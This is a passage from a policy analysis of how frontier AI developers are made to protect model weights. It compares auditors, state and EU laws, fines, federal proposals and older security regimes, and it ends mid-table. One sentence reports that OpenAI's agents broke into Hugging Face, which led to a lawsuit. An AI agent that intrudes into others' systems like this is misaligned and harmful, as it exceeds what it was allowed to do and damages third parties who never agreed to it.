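2. Developers should pay into a common fund, which pays auditors a fixed rate high enough for proper work. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year per developer, about 1% of the $900 million security budget in the worked example.
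3. A second team should repeat a share of the tests unannounced, and the certifier should plant some weaknesses to see whether the auditors find them. The developer's security chief would have to know about the planted weaknesses, so that a real thief couldn't use them.
4. Auditors who miss too much should earn less and eventually lose their accreditation. The Gujarat bonus is encouraging, but the certifier should reward accuracy and not the number of faults, or auditors will fill their reports with trivia.
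5. An auditor shouldn't certify a developer that it has recently advised or that might buy it. CMMC's three-year gap is a sensible start, though nobody has yet measured its effect.
6. Auditors should be able to examine models before release, speak to any employee in confidence, and report refusals to the certifier as well as the public.
7. Government specialists should take part in tests at SL4 and SL5, as they do at CMMC's highest level. Few private firms know how the best state hackers work, and an agency can also commission audits itself, as the American health-data regulator has done.

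A voluntary scheme could adopt almost all of this by contract, except the help of government specialists, which it would have to request. But because joining is optional, developers may refuse if the scheme assigns them auditors they didn't choose.

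## What security does the law already require of AI developers?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that address the security of frontier models, though their requirements differ. A developer can't opt out of these laws, whereas it can decline to join a certification scheme if it dislikes the auditors.

Suppose a developer called Larch writes in its security plan that it checks once a year who has access to its model weights. If the law only requires Larch to publish a plan, Larch complies by putting it on its website. If the law also requires Larch to follow the plan, it must carry out the yearly check. A yearly check may be too infrequent to catch a thief, but Larch has to do better only if the law requires a specific level of protection, such as RAND's SL3.

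| | Applies from | Publish a plan | Follow the plan | Reach a set level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | The attorney general can sue, but nobody inspects |
| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
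| European Union: AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | At most a summary | Yes, under a voluntary code | Yes, but only an "adequate" one | The European Commission's AI Office |

### California: follow your own plan

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

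The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders who might alter or copy them. Training methods aren't on the list, so a company could comply with the law and still lose a valuable new algorithm to a departing engineer.

The company decides what to promise, so it can lawfully aim for SL2. Vague promises may also be legally safer. If Larch promises that two people will approve every transfer of weights, it breaks the law whenever one person approves a transfer alone, but the state will struggle to prove that it violated a promise of "appropriate access controls".

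Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before releasing a model under that standard, so SB 53 would have allowed the change.

Nobody routinely checks whether a company follows its framework. The company has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't make it hire any. The company may black out passages to protect its security if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. The state relies mainly on employees to report violations and on a ban on materially false statements about compliance. The law protects employees from retaliation if they are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, which probably covers the engineers who guard the weights.

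The state will learn little about theft from incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied Larch's best model and nobody had yet been injured or killed, the theft alone wouldn't require Larch to tell the state.

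SB 53 could still give a private standard some legal force. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If Larch's framework promised to meet a SAFA security standard, Larch would break California law if it fell short. Larch could remove that promise from its framework, but it would have to publish the change.

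The law now requires what most leading developers were already doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists protecting model weights as a common element. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses terms from both the Californian and the European rules, devotes about two of its roughly twenty pages to security.

A safety framework can satisfy the rules without reducing risks enough. METR (2025) drew on the European code and SB 53 to publish a sample framework that companies could adapt, but warned that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

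### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 went beyond a published plan by requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and not to release models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation favoured that approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it would give the public recourse against a careless company.

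Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with California's approach. The final law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

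An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to put reasonable protections against theft in place before they began training a model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. "Reasonable" is a loose standard, but courts routinely apply it in negligence cases against drivers and doctors. Under the bill, a judge could have compared a developer's defences with those of its peers, not only with its own promises.

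Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added yearly independent audits, which no other state requires. The audits should catch a company that ignores its own plan, but they will help less when the plan itself is weak. If Larch promised a yearly access check, an auditor judging it against that promise would have to pass it as long as the check took place. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they will also have the same influence over them that the factories in Gujarat had over theirs.

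### The European Union: "adequate" protection

Of the four laws, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to achieve a certain level of security. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU, wherever the company is based, must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

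The Act doesn't define "adequate". A code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing it is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, so it has to convince the Commission by other means.

A signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This is close to SL3, which a March 2025 draft named as the minimum before the final version dropped it. The company needs defences against state agencies only if it expects them to attack.

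The code's security measures include keeping an inventory of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypting the weights in storage, checking at least every six months who has access, screening staff, and staging attacks on the company's own systems. A company can replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose, much as shops can under the payment card rules, and can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

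The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for the model itself, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the exemption may matter a great deal, because the systems around that model may also hold the training methods for the next model.

The code is much stricter than California law about reporting theft. A signatory has to send the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The AI Office can also demand documents and use technical means to examine a model, including its source code. But the Act doesn't expressly let the office search a data centre, so it would struggle to verify claims about physical security or staff vetting.

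### Are the fines large enough?

In the earlier example, a company that underspent on security saved $468 million, not counting the value of the time it gained. The table shows what it would take for the maximum fines to cancel that saving if the authorities were certain to catch the company.

| | Maximum fine | What it takes to reach $468 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 468 violations |
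| RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 157 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover of $15.6 billion |

The state fines are far too small to make underspending on security unprofitable. Unlike the American electricity standards, SB 53 doesn't count each day as a new violation, so a company that ignored one promise for a year might owe only $1 million. A company that promised little in its framework could save the whole $468 million without breaking the law.

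European fines could deter a large company. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so its maximum fine would be $390 million, slightly less than the saving. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion. If the Commission based the fine on the whole group's revenue, it could exceed $12 billion. Even with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, that would outweigh the saving and the $500 million of extra time.

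But those are maximum fines, and the Commission has to weigh how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. It would also have to show that the protection was inadequate. A developer with decent defences against criminals could correctly argue that no company can yet keep out the best state hackers.

### What might deter a developer besides a fine?

The Commission can also restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Suppose a developer with $13 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU and keeps half of that as profit. Losing the European market would cost it about $108 million a month, which would cancel out the $468 million saving in a little over four months and the full $968 million, with the extra time included, in about nine. The Commission might hesitate to take away a product that European businesses rely on, as the American government hesitated with Microsoft's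 email service.

Lawsuits are less predictable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a group of lawyers filed a class action accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

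A lawsuit over a stolen model would be harder to win than one over the Hugging Face break-in, where the company's own agents did the damage. Someone hurt by a stolen model would have to show that the weapon or cyberattack involved that model, that the developer had been careless, and that the developer should be liable for what a criminal did with it. SB 53 would help only a little. Private citizens can't sue for its penalties, but they could cite a developer's published framework as evidence of what it had promised. A House Democrat proposed a bill in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill's effect on security would depend on whether it covered harm done with stolen models.

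Disclosure requirements put some pressure on publicly traded companies. A 2023 rule requires listed American companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, unless the attorney general grants a delay for national security. Anthropic came under this rule when it went public in November 2026. But the theft of a model may not count as material, even if it endangers the public, if the company can still sell the model.

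Trade secret law gives AI developers an incentive to protect their algorithms as well as their weights, at no cost to the state. A company can sue someone for stealing a trade secret only if it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. However, the right to sue is of little use against a foreign government.

### The federal tests measure attack, not defence

No federal law sets a general standard for how well AI developers must protect their models. The government came closest in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued an export rule on the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries, and the rule attached security conditions to large data centres abroad. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

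In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require developers to get a licence or advance clearance.

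McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) reports that the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before selected companies, called trusted partners, can use it.

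The agencies finished the testing framework on time in August, and developers can choose whether to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

These tests measure how well a model can break into computers, so they do not certify its developer's security. A model could score highly while its own weights are stored on a poorly secured server. A high score shows that theft of the weights would be dangerous, but the order doesn't require the developer to improve its defences.

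Early access carries a security risk, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the order sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside review to catch mistakes. Requiring each partner to meet a stated security level would partly address the problem.

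### A voluntary accord with deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, give their oversight staff enough power, bring in independent auditors, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that such a pledge won't slow anyone down as long as companies gain more from racing ahead than they lose from safety failures.

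The companies later accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, set up an internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

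The accord is mainly about models that misbehave, so its auditors may never check who can copy the weights. The companies also hire the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the payment card scheme.

### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

Congress can override a state law by passing a conflicting one, and under its own terms SB 53 would not apply where the two conflict. The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but the Justice Department can challenge it in court. The department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law doesn't cover the protection of model weights, but a win could encourage challenges to state laws that do.

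In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed suspending some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft that would override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

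Neither draft had become law by early December, so SB 53 remained in force. If Congress only suspended the state laws, as one draft would, a developer could stop following its published plan without breaking any law in the United States. The other draft's federal duty of care might require more than SB 53 does, because a court could ask whether the plan itself was good enough.

### Proposals for the next Congress

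Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes strict rules more likely, but Trump still opposes legislation and could veto it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

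| | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power to limit how fast a company's models improve |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. Most of it would take effect only 18 months after becoming law, so even if it became law in March 2027, developers would have until September 2028 to comply with those parts.

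All three proposals focus on testing models. They would protect model weights only to the extent that the new regulator included security requirements in its standards or its instructions to testers. Evaluators working inside a company would, however, be well placed to notice if former contractors could still log in.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026, comes closer to a real security standard. It proposes that government scientists and security agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months and specify the safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which require far stronger containment for Ebola than for harmless bacteria. Federal examiners based at the leading developers would have full access to buildings and models and check that the safeguards protect each model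 from theft and misuse.

Only this federal proposal would plainly require both a set level of protection against theft and inspections to check it. It is weaker on penalties, because it doesn't specify what would happen to a developer that failed an inspection of a purely commercial model. Its section on consequences covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies that hide serious risks could face civil liability. The proposal also doesn't name its author, so it is hard to tell how much political support it has.

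Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles much technology law, published six AI safety principles in October, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She is in line to chair the committee in January, so her principles may have more influence than a longer plan from someone else.

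OpenAI has also asked for compulsory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists tests before release, independent assessment and incident reports among the company's requests. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wants the government, "not AI companies", to set the standards. Its letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), also asks for mandatory independent audits and for states to remain free to go further. Both sides support mandatory independent assessment, but a company can do so and still hope to write the standard that the assessor applies.

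### Britain's plan without a mandate

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. The plan followed a speech at the United Nations in which the prime minister promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI wants to draw on its three years of testing models and to work with developers and its American counterpart. It is concerned that some risks now emerge during development, before a model is tested for public release.

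AISI says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, and it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models for testing. It depends on their goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this arrangement has come under threat. Cooperation can help security because engineers may discuss a weakness more frankly with an adviser than with an official who can fine them. But developers can decline to take part, including those with the most to hide.

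The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the law to go further. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal power to examine models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop dangerous development. None of the ten headings mentions the theft of model weights, so Parliament could fill every gap and still leave developers to decide how well to guard their weights.

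## How well do mandatory security rules perform?

The laws that now bind AI developers are too new to have much of a record, but American rules for hospitals, chemical plants and nuclear reactors are older. These rules deserve the same scrutiny as private certificates, though their effects are harder to test. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care by comparing its members with the many chemical companies that had stayed outside it. When a law covers a whole industry, there is no such comparison group. Incidents may fall for reasons unrelated to the law, or rise more slowly than they would have without it.

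### Patients' records

HIPAA, a 1996 law, led to federal rules on how hospitals, doctors, insurers and their suppliers protect health data. Each organisation must analyse the risks to its electronic records and reduce them to a reasonable level. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces the rules at more than a million organisations.

In 2016 and 2017 the HHS Office for Civil Rights audited 166 randomly chosen organisations, most of them health care providers, and 41 of their suppliers. It checked 63 of the 166 on security. According to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), only 9 of the 63 had substantially met the duty to analyse their risks, and only 4 had managed those risks adequately. Some organisations sent irrelevant documents, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage, and others sent template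 manuals with no sign that anyone had used them.

The office checked the other 103 on privacy and on how they notified patients of breaches. About three-quarters had posted their privacy notice properly on their website. Anyone can see that a notice is missing from a website, but usually only an auditor asks to see a risk analysis. An AI law could likewise get every developer to publish a security plan without getting many of them to protect their weights.

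These results also undermine the 92% success rate that Park and Hastings gave HIPAA.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), a review by the department's internal watchdog, found that the HIPAA audits covered at most 8 of 180 requirements and none of the physical or technical safeguards. The audits found serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but the Office for Civil Rights opened follow-up reviews of only three. It then stopped auditing until December 2024, when it began checking the rules most relevant to hacking and ransomware, according to HIPAA Journal.

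The office blamed a lack of money, and its figures support that.

| | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 130 | 91 |
| Complaints received | 11,426 | 46,401 |
| Complaints per investigator | 88 | 510 |

The office had only 60 investigators in 2022, or one for every 863 complaints. Those complaints include civil rights cases, which the same staff handle. Reports of breaches affecting at least 500 people rose from 2 in 2010 to 721 in 2023. They rose by 87% between 2016 and 2022, which is a fairer comparison because the 2010 figure is so small.

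The office also said that it couldn't force an organisation to fix a problem, because the organisation could choose to pay a penalty instead. The inspector general replied that paying doesn't end the duty to comply. The office has since widened its audits to technical and physical safeguards. But in July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed another recommendation as unimplemented, which had asked the office to make sure that organisations promptly fix the problems auditors find.

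The rules have been slow to change too. The office proposed stronger security requirements in January 2025, but a May 2026 target for the final version passed without one (Alston & Bird, 2026), and the amendments are now projected for July 2027 (Bourque, 2026). The office also lost an unknown number of staff in April 2025 (Report on Patient Privacy, 2025). Baird Holm's *Office for Civil Rights Restructuring* finds that its investigations of large breaches have slowed considerably.

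In 2024, large breaches exposed the records of about 243 million people. Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024* attributes roughly 192 million of these to a single ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims. These breaches don't prove that HIPAA is useless, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Since 1996, hospitals have moved their records onto computers and ransomware has become a large criminal business. But a rule can't do much if most organisations ignore it and almost nobody checks whether they comply.

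An AI regulator would have an easier job in one respect, because it would oversee only a dozen frontier developers. Ninety-one investigators would be plenty for that many companies, if the government could hire people who understood the developers' systems and Congress kept funding their positions.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, required plants with dangerous quantities of certain chemicals to guard against theft and sabotage. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such sites, according to figures cited by Mitch and colleagues.

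More than four years after the programme began, officials had not fully approved a single plant's security plan. The programme also relied on owners to report what they stored. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owner had never told the Department of Homeland Security about the ammonium nitrate on the site, so the department had never considered whether the depot needed protection.

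Reviews improved later, but in 2020 government auditors found that the department hadn't reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and that some plants no longer found it relevant. The programme's flexible rules were meant to stay useful over time, but the advice on how to meet them still needed revising.

The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The agency in charge could no longer inspect plants or enforce the standards, and Mitch and colleagues reported in 2025 that it still could not.

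Before the lapse, inspectors had found at least one security gap in more than a third of their visits. This suggests the visits were useful, but it doesn't measure how many thefts or attacks they prevented. A private scheme has the advantage of not needing a vote in Congress to continue, but an AI security law could also avoid a lapse by having no expiry date.

### Nuclear plants and staged attacks

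A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor in the United States, and the NRC can change, suspend or revoke that licence. The operator must report events that could weaken security, and must have a plan for defeating the attackers described in the NRC's "design basis threat". The public version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, an insider who helps them, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and weapons are secret.

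RAND's security levels work similarly, but SL4 and SL5 would require private companies to stop a foreign state. The nuclear rules, which people who want strict AI rules often cite as the model, don't require operators to defend against an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. Leaving that defense to the government makes more sense for reactors than for AI companies, because the armed forces can deter an open attack on American soil but haven't deterred foreign spies from hacking American companies.

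The NRC tests the defences by staging attacks. Inspectors study the plant and choose a plan of attack. A mock assault team then tries to reach vital equipment while guards try to stop it. Both sides carry weapons that fire laser beams instead of bullets. The attackers win if they "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core.

In the 1990s these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested, even though operators knew the date months ahead and some put extra guards on duty. The NRC made the threat tougher after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and since 2005 the law has required an exercise at every plant at least once every three years. In most later years, the attackers won at no more than a few plants.

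This is better evidence than exists for HIPAA or CFATS, because each exercise tests whether the defences work. The improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller than it appears. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, which supplied the guards at about half of the plants, to manage the mock attackers as well. NRC staff still designed the attacks and judged the results. Operators also still got several weeks' notice, which real attackers wouldn't give them.

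A plant can also pass its security exercise and neglect security at other times. In March 2007 a former security manager warned the NRC that guards were sleeping at Peach Bottom, the Pennsylvania plant where control-room staff had slept on duty in the 1980s. The NRC passed the warning to the plant's owner, which found no evidence of it. One of the guards then filmed his colleagues asleep, and a television station took the video to the NRC that September. The NRC later proposed a fine of $65,000.

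A regulator of AI developers could run its own staged attacks with a similarly clear test, such as whether a team of hackers can copy 1% of a model's weights before anyone stops them. It should give as little notice as possible and choose hackers who don't also work for the developer.

### What do disclosure laws achieve?

Laws that require companies to tell people when their data is stolen are easier to evaluate, because American states adopted them at different times. California's took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these staggered dates to analyse identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009.

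In simplified form, they estimated

theft in state s in year t = αₛ + γₜ + βLₛₜ + other factors.

Here αₛ is the state's usual level of theft, and γₜ is the change common to all states that year. Lₛₜ equals 1 if the state had a disclosure law and 0 if it didn't. β is the effect of the law, the difference that remains after accounting for the other terms.

The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The study cites an estimate that breaches cause up to 35% of identity thefts whose origin is known. If the same share applies to all identity thefts, the laws prevented at most about 2% of them. The result is somewhat fragile, because an early version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. But people who receive a warning letter may be more likely to report a theft, which would hide part of the benefit.

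A comparable effect on AI security would be useful but small. In the earlier worked example, a developer that chose its own security budget left other people with an expected loss of $2,846 million. Reducing the chance of a breach by 6.1% would cut that loss by about $174 million. If the developer spent the right amount on security, the loss would fall by $1,946 million.

Even this may be too optimistic. Disclosure helps partly because people who receive a warning can change their passwords and watch their bank accounts. The public can't do anything similar after a foreign intelligence service steals a model. A report to the government could still help investigators catch the thief and help other developers fix the same weakness, but the study didn't measure these benefits.

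### RAND's proposal for a federal regulator

Mitch and colleagues' strictest design for AI, called SAFE-AI, is meant to avoid many of these weaknesses. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's existing AI centre into a regulator with power to set and enforce security rules. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate approval, to make the main decisions.

Developers would report how many calculations they used to train each model. The regulator would then assign them to tiers, for which the study gives example limits.

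| Tier | Calculations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | A plan to stop state attackers, regular audits, continuous reports and government hacking tests |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A plan to meet the basic standards, and yearly audits |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration, the basic standards and self-attestation |

The basic standards might roughly match SL3. The extra requirements for Tier 1, the strictest tier, would aim for SL3 to SL4, which is still below SL5.

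Tier 3, the lowest tier, has no lower limit. It covers models trained with less than a third of the calculations used for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³. Taken literally, the plan would require a student who trained a tiny language model to register it and defend it against organised crime. A workable law would need to exempt such models.

The plan would give developers 72 hours to report a significant security incident, such as unauthorised access or the copying of data. Unlike California's law, it would cover incidents that hurt no one, so Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems could count. Every three months, developers would also report failed break-ins and how quickly they had detected and dealt with attacks.

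The regulator's staff would inspect buildings, interview engineers and check whether people follow the security plan. For some developers, hackers from the NSA or CISA would attack the model and its supporting systems and give the regulator the results. They already do this free of charge for defence contractors. Using government staff would largely remove the commercial conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their auditors. Employees could report violations in confidence, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

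A developer that failed an inspection would first get a list of repairs, with perhaps 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it, publish its name or stop it from training or releasing frontier models until it had fixed the problem.

### Would the fines deter a developer?

The suggested fines start at $100,000 for moderate violations such as late incident reports. For critical ones, such as wilful negligence, they start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. In millions of dollars, the fine after d days is therefore

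10 + 5d.

In the worked example, a developer saved $468 million by underspending. If the time it gained was worth $500 million, its total benefit was $968 million. The fine would exceed $468 million after 92 days and $968 million after 192 days.

However, the study suggests capping a developer's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. It would still be $268 million better off than if it had paid for proper security, not counting the time it gained. Fines could reach $468 million only if annual revenue were at least $23.4 billion, and $968 million only if it were at least $48.4 billion.

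The cap is meant to protect small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a frontier developer can pay. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no revenue yet would have a cap of zero. A cap based on AI research spending would suit such companies better.

The grace period weakens the fines further. A developer that underspends for a year, fails an inspection and fixes everything within 30 days pays no fine and keeps what it saved. The fines would therefore punish slow repairs more than underspending. To deter underspending, the regulator would also have to fine developers for the time before the inspection, at least when they knew about the weakness.

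The cost of a suspension has no cap. If the company with $10 billion in revenue keeps half of it as profit, stopping all its sales for a little over ten weeks would cost it $968 million. Halting only the next model's training would cost less at first but would give rivals time to catch up, which a company in a close race might fear more than a fine. The NRC used this kind of power in 1987, when it ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. But officials might hesitate to use it against a developer that agencies rely on, as they did with Microsoft.

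### Is training compute still a fair measure of risk?

SAFE-AI's tiers depend on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which Mitch and colleagues treat as a rough measure of what the model can do. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it can secure the model from the first day. Compute is also a single number that an inspector can check against computer logs and electricity bills, whereas companies can argue for months about the results of capability tests.

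The relationship between compute and ability changes, though. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would, after t months, take

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8).

After two years, an equally capable model would need only an eighth as many calculations and would fall into Tier 2. After less than seven years it would fall into Tier 3, where its developer would assess its own compliance. These dates assume that the number of calculations needed halves every eight months. That halving time is uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, but the number is clearly falling. SAFE-AI's board could lower the limits, but each reduction would bring in more developers,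 including some whose models were no longer close to the frontier.

Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on a stronger model's answers, or by letting it work longer on each question. Neither method necessarily adds much to the small model's own training compute. A thief would care about what the model can do, and whether a public model can already do the same.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Such a law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. This suits security well, because a company's staff, buildings and training methods need protection whichever model it is working on. But a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply and escape the rules.

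Compute is still a reasonable way to decide whom to inspect first, but a poor way to decide how strong the defences should be. A sensible law would cover developers that spend heavily on AI, plus any other company whose model proves dangerous in tests. It would base the required security level on the model's abilities, as Google DeepMind's framework already does.

### RAND's ratings of the four options

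Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI against three alternatives. SecureAI would set conditions for selling to federal agencies, and FASSO is the industry's own certification scheme. Under the third alternative, companies would regulate themselves and cooperate with the government on particular problems, for instance by sharing intelligence about hackers or getting help vetting staff.

| | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
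|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI (federal law) | High | High | Heavy |
| SecureAI (federal purchasing) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO (industry certification) | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The ranking is plausible, since a law can cover developers that would refuse to join a scheme and can require defences they wouldn't choose to pay for. According to the study, the industry's option also has some advantages, because companies may take more care over rules they helped to write and their engineers may find cheaper ways to achieve the same protection.

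But the ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are. They interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom worked for AI developers at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration in early 2025. Even the burden rating is uncertain, because they imply in one comparison that FASSO's burden would be light but call it moderate in another.

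SAFE-AI's high scores also depend on its regulator doing its job. HIPAA would have scored well for compliance on paper too, because it covers the whole industry and carries penalties, but its regulator then went seven years without an audit. CFATS had legal force until Congress let it lapse. A fairer comparison would give SAFE-AI a range of scores, from high if Congress funds it and keeps its rules current to perhaps no better than FASSO's if Congress doesn't.

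## Who has the right to set the rules?

A scheme could make models safer even if the people running it had no good claim to be in charge. A body is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept its decisions, even ones they dislike. A football team that concedes a doubtful penalty usually accepts the result, because the referee doesn't work for the other side and both clubs agreed to the rules beforehand.

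Political scientists commonly judge a rule-setting body by whether the people affected have a say (input legitimacy), whether the body follows an open and fair procedure (throughput legitimacy), and whether its decisions serve those people (output legitimacy). For frontier AI security, the people affected include developers, their customers and anyone a stolen model could harm.

| | Industry consortium | Co-regulated body | Government agency |
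|---|---|---|---|
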